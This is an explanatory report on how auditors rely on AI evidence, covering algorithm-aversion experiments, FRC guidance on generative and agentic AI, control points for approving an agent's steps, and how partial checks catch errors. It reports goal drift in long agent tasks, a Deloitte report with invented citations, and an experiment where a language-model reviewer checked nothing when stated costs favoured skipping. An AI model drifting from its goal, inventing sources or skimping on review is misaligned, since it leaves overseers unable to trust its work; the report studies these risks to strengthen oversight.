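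The objective version still left plenty of room for bias, because management had used only the two property price indices that gave the highest values, out of the three the audit firm had examined.

The auditors then recommended an adjustment. The average amounts were:

| Source of the firm's evidence | Management's inputs subjective | Management's inputs objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
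| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

An auditor who fully accepted the firm's figure would have proposed a $28 million adjustment. When management's inputs were objective, auditors proposed 71 percent of that amount if the firm's figure came from human specialists, but only 40 percent if it came from the AI system. When the inputs were subjective, the difference between the two sources was small and not statistically significant. These percentages resemble weights of advice, but they are measured from management's figure rather than the auditor's own.

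In this case, auditors' aversion to the AI tool favours management. If the firm's figure was right, the average adjustment proposed on AI evidence would leave earnings overstated by $16.8 million when inputs were objective, compared with $8.2 million when the evidence came from human specialists. Only the first overstatement would exceed the $10 million materiality threshold. Managers also choose their own methods, and switching to a different price index changes the collateral value of every loan. A client could therefore make a biased estimate look objective and benefit from the auditor's doubts about the AI system.

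Commerford and colleagues explain the result through relative weighting. When two pieces of evidence conflict, people who find one more convincing give the other less weight. The researchers argue that algorithm aversion strengthens this effect. Auditors rated management's evidence as better when its inputs were objective, regardless of where the contrary evidence came from. But a better rating led to clearly smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI system. On this account, aversion changed how auditors used management's evidence but not how good they thought it was.

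Doubt about the AI system's competence may also have contributed, since auditors worried more about its expertise than about the human specialists'. The combined effect of source and inputs remained significant after the researchers controlled for this concern, so they concluded that credibility did not drive the result. But the same control reduced the variation associated with the source alone by about two thirds. The auditors also rated their concern after proposing an adjustment, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

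The role of objective inputs is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors because they could not correctly identify the source of the firm's evidence or management's method. Twelve of these were in the group with AI evidence and objective inputs, about a quarter of that group, compared with three to nine in each of the others. With all 199 included, the interaction between source and inputs was no longer significant (p = 0.16, one-tailed). Excluding more people from one group than from the others can create differences that random assignment is meant to prevent, although inattentive participants add noise, as the researchers point out.

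### How much the specialist explains

Auditors may discount an AI figure partly because they can't see how the system reached it. Commerford and Holman tested this with 98 audit managers with an average of seven years' experience. In the claims-reserve case, management's estimate was $560 million and the specialist's was $588 million. The $28 million difference exceeded the materiality threshold. The estimates differed because management expected people to travel 16 percent less after the pandemic than in the past, while the specialist expected 10 percent less, which would mean more accidents and claims.

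The specialist was again either human or an AI system. Some managers received a memo that briefly outlined the assumptions and method. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast. The average proposed adjustments were:

| Specialist | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

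With the brief memo, managers proposed $6.4 million less when the evidence came from the AI system than when it came from the human specialist. With the detailed memo, the amounts did not differ significantly. The researchers' explanation is that people who can't examine an argument closely rely on simple cues, such as whether an expert is human, and that more detail lets them judge the evidence itself. The detailed memo increased managers' agreement with the AI system's assumptions, but not with the human specialist's.

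The overall pattern fitted the prediction (p = 0.04), but neither the rise for the AI system nor the fall for the human specialist was significant by itself at the usual 5 percent level. Almost half of the narrowing came from managers relying less on the human, so a firm that adds detail to its specialists' memos might get smaller adjustments from some teams. Nobody knows the correct reserve, so the experiment can't establish whether managers trusted the human too much after reading the brief memo or too little after reading the detailed one.

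### Learning and static algorithms

The type of algorithm may also matter. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) compared static algorithms, whose methods stay fixed, with learning algorithms, which can find new predictors and change their weights over time. Auditors might prefer a static algorithm because its results are easier to document, or a learning algorithm because it can respond to changing conditions. The Accounting Review has since published the work, according to *Study*, a 2025 release by Gies College of Business.

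In 2021, 100 auditors in the first experiment reviewed an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had already recorded a loss of $13.2 million on the patent, and the audit firm's software implied a further loss of $10.5 million. The researchers described the software as either static or learning, and gave the auditors forecasts that made future natural gas prices look either more or less uncertain.

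When prices looked very uncertain, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million with the learning algorithm and $5.0 million with the static one. When prices looked more predictable, the averages were $5.7 million and $6.7 million, a difference that was not significant. The interaction between algorithm type and price uncertainty was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), but the difference under high uncertainty was not quite significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.06).

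The second experiment involved 145 people recruited online, all with business or economics degrees. They valued the patent themselves before seeing the software's figure, which was always 20 percent lower than theirs. Under high uncertainty, they gave the learning algorithm a weight of 0.75 and the static one 0.63. Under low uncertainty, the weights were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.64. A similar pattern in two different groups is more convincing than either experiment alone.

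But the participants were responding to a description, since no algorithm learned anything during the experiments. A real learning algorithm deserves more weight only if it has learned from relevant data. If gas prices are uncertain because of a war unlike anything in the algorithm's data, the ability to learn may not help much. The algorithm may also have changed since the firm approved it. An audit team that hears its tool is "adaptive" should therefore ask how accurate it has been in similar conditions.

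### How the client responds

Managers often resist adjustments that reduce profit, so the amount recorded in the financial statements also depends on how they respond to the auditor's evidence. Auditors in the 2019 working paper thought management would be harder to convince with evidence from an AI system than from human specialists.

An experiment with 115 financial executives, which Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie published in the Review of Accounting Studies in 2024, suggests that this worry may be exaggerated. According to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), 62 percent of the participants were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They assessed the value of a fictitious company's patent after receiving an estimate from its auditor. The researchers told them whether the company used human specialists or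 an AI system for its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI system.

When the company used AI, executives moved nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's recommendation if an AI system had produced it, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. They also rated the AI estimate as more reasonable. When the company used only human specialists, executives rated the two kinds of audit evidence as almost equally reasonable.

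The company's use of AI was part of the experiment's scenario, so the result does not establish that real experience with AI makes managers more receptive. Wisconsin School of Business nonetheless presents it as evidence about managers whose companies already use AI. A simpler explanation is that managers who rely on AI for their own figure find it awkward to reject the auditor's figure for coming from AI.

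Clients may be less willing to concede when an adjustment surprises them. Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, asked financial executives how much they planned to concede on a patent valuation. When the adjustment was within the range they expected, they planned to concede more if it was supported by AI evidence than if human specialists had proposed it. When it was larger than they expected, they planned to concede less to the AI-supported adjustment and saw the AI evidence as less credible. AI evidence could therefore lose its advantage with clients when its figure differs most from theirs. These were plans made before a negotiation, so actual concessions might differ.

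Even if a client is more willing to accept adjustments based on AI evidence, the correction may be smaller because the auditor discounts that evidence and proposes less. Suppose the client in the bank experiment accepts 60 percent of an adjustment based on human evidence and 72 percent of one based on AI evidence. With objective inputs, the average proposals would lead to corrections of $11.9 million for human evidence and $8.1 million for AI evidence.

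### Reconciling aversion with over-reliance

Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors’ reliance on expert system output*, studied how auditors used an expert system, software that draws on the knowledge of human experts, to evaluate loan-loss reserves. Swinney found that auditors relied too heavily on the system's output, and relied more on negative output than on positive output. Kelly, Ribar and Willingham (1986) had already described an expert system for the same task in *Interim report on the development of an expert system*.

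The explanation was that auditors are accountable to others in their firm, so they look for conclusions those people will accept. Output based on expert knowledge seems acceptable, and in a conservative firm, bad news about a client's reserve may seem safer than good news.

Auditors can be averse to AI advice and still over-rely on it. They show aversion if they give it less weight than they would give the same advice from a person, and they over-rely on it if they give it more weight than it deserves. Suppose the AI figure in the bank experiment deserved a weight of only 30 percent because the system had missed some collateral. Auditors who moved 40 percent of the way toward it would have over-relied on it, but they would still show aversion if they moved 71 percent of the way for a person. This could reconcile the bank experiment with Swinney's results without assuming any change in how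 auditors think. Neither study can confirm this explanation, which would require both a human comparison and a known standard for how much weight the advice deserved.

A preference for figures that support the client and avoid an argument does not by itself explain how auditors respond to advice. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* cites evidence that auditors sometimes rely too much on weak evidence supporting a clean opinion, which fits such a preference, but Swinney's auditors relied more on negative output.

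The newer audit experiments can't separate aversion to AI from reluctance to challenge management, because the firm's evidence always implied lower profit. A future experiment could also include AI and human evidence that the allowance is too high. If auditors discounted the AI evidence whether it implied higher or lower profit, they would probably be averse to the tool. If they discounted it only when it contradicted management's preferred figure, they might be using the tool's novelty as an excuse to avoid a dispute.

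The type of task can't explain the conflict by itself, since Swinney studied loan losses and so did Commerford and colleagues. Narrower features of the task seem to matter more. The bank experiment varied how objective management's inputs were, and the patent experiments varied how uncertain future prices were. These designs can separate the effects of those features from the effects of the source or type of advice, though some of the effects are statistically weak.

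Accountability may play a role, but none of the newer experiments on estimates varied it. They do suggest that a firm's formal approval is not enough to prevent aversion to AI evidence. In the bank experiment, auditors gave similar ratings of how credible their firm considered the AI and human sources, yet they discounted the AI evidence. In Commerford and Holman's study, managers were slightly more likely to see the AI system as an approved source than they were the human specialists, but when given a brief memo they still proposed smaller adjustments based on the AI system's evidence. The engagement partner's preferences may matter more than the firm's approval. In Koreff and Perreault's experiment, for example, a tool's reputation affected auditors only when the partner thought earlier audits had been too skeptical.

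The age of the technology is the hardest explanation to test. The tools, the auditors and the firms' procedures all changed between Swinney's study and the bank experiment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the technology. Familiarity may reduce aversion, but few participants had used AI on an audit. In Commerford and Holman's study, 18 percent had some experience with AI systems, and controlling for it changed the results little. Ulla and Commerford come closest to testing the technology because they compared two descriptions of an algorithm within the same study, but they had no human adviser and so could not measure algorithm aversion. None of the newer experiments gave auditors a generative assistant that could answer questions about its estimate.

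None of these newer experiments planted a known error in the AI system's estimate either. Swinney may be a partial exception, because finding over-reliance requires some standard for how much reliance the output deserved. In the bank case, management's choice of indices made its figure suspicious but didn't make the firm's figure correct. The newer experiments therefore measure how far auditors follow a tool, but not how well they can tell when it is wrong.

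A direct test would give auditors reports from either a person or an AI system, with an error planted in half the reports of each kind, such as a building's mortgage counted twice. An auditor who always moves 40 percent of the way toward an AI figure would seem suitably skeptical when the figure was wrong but too doubtful when it was right.

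## Using generative assistants to draft and review workpapers

A model that estimates loan losses gives the auditor one figure to accept or adjust. A generative assistant may produce a five-page workpaper with dozens of fluently written statements, most of them right. The auditor has to choose which statements to check and notice anything the assistant left out. The useful measure of a review is therefore how many of the draft's errors the reviewer finds, but there is still very little evidence on this from auditors.

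### From research to whole tests

In 2024 audit teams used these assistants narrowly. PCAOB staff asked a limited number of firms and companies about them for the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024), and described use as "currently limited but evolving quickly". Firms used generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, according to WICPA's *PCAOB releases report on auditors and generative AI* (2024). Summarising accounting policies and legal documents was still a potential use. Firms the staff didn't speak to may have been further ahead.

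One research tool from that period is DARTbot, which Deloitte built to give audit guidance and research complex accounting topics. It appears among the firms' announcements collected by Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

The uses under discussion in 2026 are much closer to the audit evidence. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes two hypothetical tools, one that summarises a client's board minutes and one that reads revenue contracts and selects the riskier ones for testing. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool that links each reporting requirement to the matching passages in a client's report, checks the arithmetic and highlights changes between versions. Auditors generally viewed such tools positively, especially for standardised tasks, although the researchers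 called their results mixed. KPMG went further in a trial, running more than 100 agents alongside a whole audit. Because these are examples and trials, they are a better guide to what firms are preparing for than to what an ordinary team does today.

The wider the task, the more work a full check involves:

| Task | What the auditor receives | What a full check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An answer about an accounting rule | Reading the relevant part of the standard |
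| Summary | A few pages about a long document | Reading the whole document |
| Contract reading | Extracted terms or a risk score | Reading the contract |
| Pre-filled workpaper | A draft of the work, evidence and conclusion | Comparing each statement with the evidence and looking for gaps |
| Multi-step test | Results and a write-up | Checking the choices made at each step as well as the results |

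### The FRC's three risks

The FRC wrote its guidance for the central teams that develop AI tools and the methods for using them. It covers three risks to audit quality: the tool's output may be deficient, people may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the output is right and the team uses it as intended.

The FRC lists five faults in the output of language models. The invented examples below assume that a client's board minutes record a dispute with its largest customer over $6 million of invoices.

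| Fault | Meaning | Example in a summary of the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model makes something up | The summary reports a settlement that the minutes never mention |
| Omission | Something that belongs in the output is missing | The summary leaves out the dispute |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning or emphasis | The summary calls the dispute a routine billing query |
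| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion does not follow | The summary concludes that the customer will pay because it paid last year |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the output conflict | The summary gives the amount as $6 million on one page and $600,000 on another |

Auditors can cause some of these faults themselves. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background. Outdated information in the memo changes what the tool emphasises, and the output leaves out matters it should cover. In another, the auditor asks a tool to assess a client's controls one by one and combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable.

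An auditor can misuse a tool's output even when it contains no errors. Suppose a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and correctly summarises the ones it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations, such as a promise to clean up a site, that could require the client to record a liability. Testing the tool's accuracy would not prevent this, because the tool did what it was built to do.

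The risk of an unsuitable method is easiest to see when an assistant replaces a sample. A firm might have an assistant read all 5,000 contracts instead of having people test 60. The FRC points out that the work on each contract may then be less conclusive than traditional testing, and accepts that comparing the two approaches numerically may be impossible. The firm therefore has to use judgment, and its method must not overstate how persuasive the tool's output is.

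The FRC groups ways to reduce deficient output under system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. A firm can rely less on one if it relies more on another. If a tool did well in testing and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to what the tool will do on a real audit, and the review may need to be more extensive.

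The FRC also lets a firm tolerate more deficient outputs from an AI procedure if the procedure still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives. This is sensible, since people miss things too. But to apply it, a firm needs some idea of how often the tool and the traditional procedure each miss a misstatement. When the FRC questioned the six largest UK firms in 2024, none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality.

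### How much the guidance covers automation bias

Daniel Clark chairs the technology faculty board of ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he welcomed the guidance's reference to automation bias but was disappointed to find it "buried in just a single paragraph" on page 35. He called the content on the subject tiny compared with the detail on process and compliance.

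Clark is wrong that the FRC mentions automation bias in only one paragraph. It also does so when discussing decisions at control points, the review of outputs, the oversight of agents and the training for the board-minutes tool. His broader complaint is fair, though, because in most of these places the FRC only tells readers to be aware of the bias. On page 35 it suggests training staff in strategies for avoiding the bias but does not describe any, so a firm could follow the advice by showing staff a slide that defines the term.

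General worry about AI is unlikely to make auditors scrutinize a draft. Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows* reports that 72 percent of accounting professionals in a study for ICAS, the Scottish accountancy body, feared that generative AI could produce errors or reach incorrect decisions. An auditor can share that fear and still accept a draft because it reads well and the deadline is close.

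Clark also wanted advice on working with vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, thought the guidance offered too little for smaller firms, which lack the specialist teams the FRC assumes. Certification may protect their auditors less, so more depends on the person who reads the output.

### Approving an agent's next step

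In an agentic system, a person can intervene before the work is finished, at what the FRC calls control points. An agent might pause when an intermediate result is ready, before it takes a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. The auditor can then review the result, authorise the next step, choose a different one or stop the agent.

Suppose an AI agent tests whether a client recorded its December sales in the right year. It selects the invoices, fetches the delivery records, matches the two, investigates the differences and drafts the workpaper. If each step is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, at least one step will be wrong in about 14 percent of runs. If an auditor checks every step and catches half the errors, about 7 percent of runs will still contain an error.

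The earliest steps deserve the closest check. If the agent selects only invoices dated in December, it leaves out goods that the client delivered in December but invoiced in January. The workpaper will omit those sales even if every later step is correct. An auditor who sees the selection rule before the agent continues can correct it in a minute. After the agent finishes, the auditor would have to notice that invoices are missing from a set in which everything matches.

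An AI system can also drift from its goal during a long task. The FRC explains that a system may repeatedly compress the original instruction to save space in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can consider at one time. Small changes in wording can add up to a different instruction. If the approval screen shows only the latest result, the auditor has nothing to compare it with. The FRC suggests having the system keep a record of its goal, its current state and its main intermediate outputs. Showing the original goal at every control point would also make sense.

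Control points work only if the person is willing to withhold approval. The FRC says a poor decision at a control point, possibly caused by automation bias, can make an agent's output deficient. Adding control points may not help. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that auditors were less skeptical when false alarms were common. Approval requests that are almost always fine could have a similar effect, although nobody in that experiment supervised an agent. A firm would probably do better with a few control points at steps that are hard to reverse or that determine everything after them.

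The FRC's contract-review example leaves most of the decisions to the tool. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refund rights, and then assesses the ones that need judgment. Ordinary software turns the results into a score, and the auditor tests the contracts above a threshold. The model's prompt instructs it to refer a term to a person when its assessment is uncertain, but by default nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract.

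The weak point is a term that the model misses without flagging any doubt. The contract gets a low score with no questions raised, so nobody opens it. The FRC warns that tools can sound confident when they are wrong, so an absence of questions is weak evidence that the extraction went well. The FRC wants auditors who test the selected contracts to watch for signs of a wider problem, such as a refund clause that the tool missed. As with unflagged journal entries, reading a random selection of the other contracts would be a better test.

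### Reading the board minutes anyway

Auditors read board minutes to learn about events that may affect the financial statements, such as lawsuits, planned closures or trouble with a lender. In the FRC's example, the summarising tool works in four steps:

1. Software splits the minutes into segments and gives each a fixed identifier.
2. The language model summarises each meeting separately.
3. The model then considers all the meetings together, looking for themes that emerge only over the whole year.
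4. The model combines these results into a final summary.

Specialists write the prompts in advance, instructing the model to follow the headings in the minutes, include a matter if its relevance is unclear, add nothing that is not in the minutes, and cite the segment that supports each part of the summary. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but does not require perfect accuracy.

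The auditor still has to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. They also have to look more closely at the cited segments if part of the summary conflicts with what they know about the client or affects the risk assessment. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system could make the full reading unnecessary, but decided that current models might not produce good enough summaries consistently.

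The tool saves less time than its name suggests, because the firm's method still requires the auditor to read the minutes in full. If a client has 240 pages of minutes, an auditor needs eight hours to read them at two minutes a page, and two more to write up the important points. With the tool, the auditor still reads for eight hours, then spends half an hour correcting the draft. This saves 1.5 hours out of ten, all of it from writing. If the auditor instead checked only the summary's cited statements, and there were 45 of them at two minutes each, the whole job would take 1.5 hours. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from skipping the full reading.

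A survey of office workers also suggests that checking uses up much of the time AI saves. The 6,000 respondents, who were not specifically auditors, reported saving about 11 hours a week with AI and spending more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026). If the 11 hours don't already account for this work, the net saving is less than five hours. These savings are self-reported and may be inaccurate, and the AI company Glean sponsors the institute behind the survey. In the same survey, 41 percent said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, which in an audit would leave a junior unable to answer a reviewer's questions about a workpaper.

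The tool may be worth having even if it saves little time. The March minutes might mention that a customer is paying slowly, the July minutes that the client raised that customer's credit limit, and the October minutes that the sales director resigned. An auditor who reads the minutes over several days could easily fail to connect these facts, but a summary of themes might put them side by side. The FRC likewise expects the tool to reveal points the auditor may miss. A firm could test whether the summary improves quality by comparing the risks that teams identify with and without it.

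The summary may also make the auditor's reading of the minutes worse. An auditor who sees the summary first knows which matters the tool flagged as important and may skim the other pages for confirmation. The FRC's example does not specify which to read first. Reading the minutes first would give the auditor an independent view to compare with the summary, much as making an estimate before seeing a model's figure does. But the auditor would then lose the chance to focus that reading on the areas the tool identified, which is one of the reasons for using it.

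The value of the full reading depends on how often summaries leave out something important. In the example, skipping the full reading would save another seven hours. If missing the customer dispute would do as much harm as wasting 200 hours, the full reading is worthwhile when the chance that the summary omits the dispute is above 3.5 percent, assuming the reader always notices it. If the reader notices it only half the time, the chance must be above 7 percent.

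A firm could use such a figure to decide how much testing it needs. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3.5 percent of summaries have an important omission, it would have to test the summaries of about 85 sets of minutes and find no important omissions. If an omission did ten times as much harm, the acceptable rate would fall to 0.35 percent and the firm would have to test about 850. A few successful demonstrations would not be enough for auditors to stop reading the minutes.

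### Missing facts and false citations

If a summary makes a false claim about the $6 million dispute and cites a source, the error takes much less work to detect than if the summary omits the dispute. For example, if it claims that the parties settled and cites segment 7.3 of the March minutes, the auditor can open the segment and see within two minutes that it records no settlement. If the summary omits the dispute, there is no citation for the auditor to check, and all 45 citations it does contain can be correct.

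To find false statements in a summary, an auditor has to check only the statements it contains, but finding an omission may require reading the entire source. Suppose the summary omits a dispute mentioned on one page of a 240-page source. An auditor who reads 48 pages at random has a 20 percent chance of reading that page, and must then remember that the summary did not include the dispute.

Citations can make omissions in a draft workpaper harder to notice. Checking 45 citations and finding them all correct feels like a thorough review, so the reviewer may sign off without reading the rest of the minutes.

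Distortions fall in between. The citation leads to the right passage, but the reviewer has to compare the wording closely to see that "the customer refuses to pay" is not a billing query. A reviewer who checks only the customer's name and the amount will miss the difference.

Even false citations can reach the client when nobody checks them. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report on its system for enforcing welfare obligations. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted the false references, and a corrected version of the report disclosed the use of generative AI.

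Deloitte's review of the report clearly failed. Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks, yet the firm delivered the report to its client without catching the false references. The report was not an audit of financial statements, so it doesn't show how often errors survive in workpapers. Outsiders found the false references because the report was public and they could look for the papers. Audit workpapers are confidential, so outsiders can't check them this way, and when a workpaper omits a fact, there is no reference to look up.

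### How much a partial check finds

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how error detection changes with the amount of checking. The reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI drafts based on companies' financial statements. The researchers planted errors in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of a statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. The researchers tested each number of lookups on 25 defective drafts.

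| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With no lookups, the reviewer had only the draft and caught no errors. The first lookup helped most, because the reviewer chose a suspicious line and found the error about twice as often as a random choice would have. Each further lookup added only about eight percentage points. A quick, well-chosen check may therefore catch a useful share of errors, but here it missed two thirds of them, and finding the rest required checking nearly everything.

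The researchers also told the reviewer how often drafts were wrong, that each lookup took three minutes and that each missed error added ten hours (600 minutes). A full check takes 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts are defective. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and switched between the two near that rate.

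This matters for firms that use one language model to review another's work, which the FRC lists as a possible safeguard. If the reviewing model's instructions understate the time lost to a missed error, it may sensibly check nothing. When that loss is 100 hours instead of ten, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from 4.5 percent to 0.45 percent. The experiment is weak evidence about human reviewers, who get tired, and its statements had only nine lines. Comparing a figure with its source is also much easier than deciding whether a summary treats a dispute fairly.

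People can work well with an assistant when the task is narrow and the source is easy to consult. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites its sources on court cases in which a creditor may win because the other party has not responded. Reviewers had to decide whether each case met a list of requirements, such as proof that the borrower had agreed to the debt. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Their review time fell by 24 to 34 percent, depending on the requirement, though the difference was not statistically significant for two of them.

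The researchers found no evidence that reviewers with the assistant missed more of what they were looking for. This is encouraging for tasks such as extracting the terms of a loan covenant, where the auditor knows which terms to look for and can see when one is missing. Board minutes are harder because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. The study used court files, so the size of the benefit in an audit is unknown.

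### How the label on a draft affects its reviewer

To test for automation bias as NFRA's staff define it, researchers have to give reviewers identical drafts labelled as either a tool's or a person's work. A January 2026 trial did this with managers in finance or human resources, according to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). The managers reviewed drafts with planted errors, which for those in finance were documents such as budgets. The researchers randomly told participants that the drafts came from an AI tool, a human employee they supervised, or "ALEX-3, an AI employee".

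In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, participants had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, and 813 gave usable responses. Overall, the differences between the three groups were small and not statistically significant, so on average these managers did not show automation bias in NFRA's sense. They may still have checked poorly, since all three groups could have missed the same errors.

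Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the drafts monitored them 16 percent less than those who thought an AI tool had written them. They also relied more on additional reviews by others, and assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI.

This finding needs more caution than some accounts give it. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, published by BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. It does not say that the overall effect was not statistically significant. About 23 percent of the managers in the initial survey worked at companies with AI agents on their organization charts. If the share was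 similar among the 813, the subgroup had roughly 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The public registration does not mention this subgroup, but the full analysis plan, which is not public, may.

If a firm gives an AI agent a human name and a place on the audit team, a reviewer may start to treat the agent as someone who can answer for the work. The firm loses nothing by avoiding these labels.

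The trial also suggests that asking for another review is a poor sign of careful checking. When an extra review was free, 98 percent of the control group asked for one, but only 45 percent did when it carried a cost. On an audit, a junior loses very little by passing a draft to the manager. If the junior expects the manager to catch any errors and the manager assumes the junior has compared the draft with its sources, both may sign the workpaper without opening the minutes.

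### Motivation after the assistant has done the work

Drafting with an assistant may also affect the auditor's later tasks. Holmstrom and Peters predict that automating a task with generative AI makes auditors less motivated by the work itself, and that this worsens their judgment on later work done without the assistant. They argue that auditors who hand over the analysis have less control over their work, less chance to improve their skills and less contact with colleagues. Earlier research links motivation by the work itself to considering a wider range of evidence and being more willing to raise audit problems.

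Their paper is a proposal for a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess a study's design before the researchers collect the data, so it contains predictions but no results. In the first planned experiment, junior auditors either complete a task about a loan-loss allowance themselves or prompt a generative assistant to complete it. They then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of whether they think past an intuitive wrong answer. In the second experiment, more senior auditors do the same kind of loan-loss task and then make a judgment on another part of the audit.

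The second experiment also tests a possible remedy. Before the later task, some auditors rank reasons for finding work rewarding, while others rank items unrelated to auditing. If lost motivation is the cause, thinking about these reasons should help auditors who used the assistant more than it helps those who did the work themselves. If it helped both groups equally, that would suggest that the assistant did not cause the problem.

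The opposite result is also plausible, since auditors who are spared a routine calculation may have more energy for a difficult judgment later. The study can detect either effect because it compares later performance with and without the assistant. It can't show whether auditors would catch an assistant's mistake, because the assistant can complete the study's loan-loss task correctly without human help.

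## Interventions that aim to calibrate reliance

Firms can try to change how auditors use a tool by training them, redesigning its interface or changing the order of their work. Many of these interventions only make auditors follow the tool more often. That helps if they were rejecting correct outputs, but it can do harm if they also accept more wrong ones. Helping auditors judge when to follow the tool is harder to do and to test.

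### More reliance or better choices

Suppose a tool is right 90 percent of the time and a firm trains its auditors to use it. In this invented case, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that auditors follow | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs that auditors follow | 30% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 61% | 76% |
| Expected loss per output | 0.66 | 0.78 |

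A decision is correct if the auditor follows a right output or overrides a wrong one. Before training, the share of correct decisions is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61. After training, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, so by this measure the training worked.

But the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. An auditor who rejects a correct output may waste an afternoon on extra testing, while one who follows a wrong output may leave a material misstatement in the accounts. The table assumes that following a wrong output costs ten units and rejecting a correct one costs one unit:

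before training: 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.66

after training: 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.78

The auditors are right more often, but their errors do more harm in total. At these rates, the training makes outcomes worse whenever following a wrong output is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. If it were ten times as harmful, the training would help only if the tool were right more than about 94 percent of the time.

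The auditors have also become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Before training, they were 30 percentage points more likely to follow a correct output than a wrong one, but afterwards they were only 20 points more likely. If they had instead followed 80 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones after training, the expected loss would have fallen to 0.38.

An experiment in which the tool is always right can't detect this kind of harm. The researchers would see only the rise from 60 to 80 percent and might well call it a success. Most experiments that have tested interventions on auditors have this limitation.

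### Letting auditors choose an input

Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, cites research in which people were more willing to use a decision aid if they had helped develop it. An audit firm could apply this by letting auditors set one of a model's inputs. Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, studied how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect depended on auditors' external locus of control, which is how strongly they believe outside forces determine what happens to them. Auditors at the same firm may therefore respond differently to providing input.

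Holmstrom, who also worked on the 2024 study, had tested a related idea in her dissertation with 161 senior auditors from two Big Four firms. The case concerned a warranty accrual, the amount a company sets aside for future claims on its products. The audit team's estimate was materially higher than management's. Some auditors chose which product factors the estimate should consider and briefly explained their choice, while others read that their team had already chosen. All the auditors then opened a sealed envelope containing the same dollar figure, so choosing gave them a feeling of control without changing the result.

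Holmstrom also varied how the estimate was produced. Some auditors read that it came from a predictive model in a data analytics tool, and saw only the inputs and the result. Others saw an Excel calculation with the steps shown. None of the auditors used real software, and all of them rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely management's accrual was to be materially misstated. A higher rating meant more reliance on the audit team's estimate.

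In the full sample, neither choosing an input nor seeing the calculation made a significant difference. Holmstrom then divided the auditors by how familiar they were with warranties. Among those who had the predictive model, the average ratings were:

| Familiarity with warranties | Team chose the inputs | Auditor chose an input |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6.48 | 5.22 |
| Higher | 4.08 | 5.38 |

Choosing an input seems to have increased reliance among the more familiar auditors and reduced it among the others. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.024), but the increase among the more familiar auditors was not significant by itself (p = 0.12), and it comes from a comparison of groups of 12 and 16 people.

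Holmstrom suggests that the less familiar auditors may have relied blindly on the model when someone else chose its inputs, and that being involved in the choice reduced this. If she is right, input control can curb blind reliance as well as raise reliance. But the estimate never contained a known error, so the drop from 6.48 to 5.22 could equally mean that auditors had started to doubt a sound figure.

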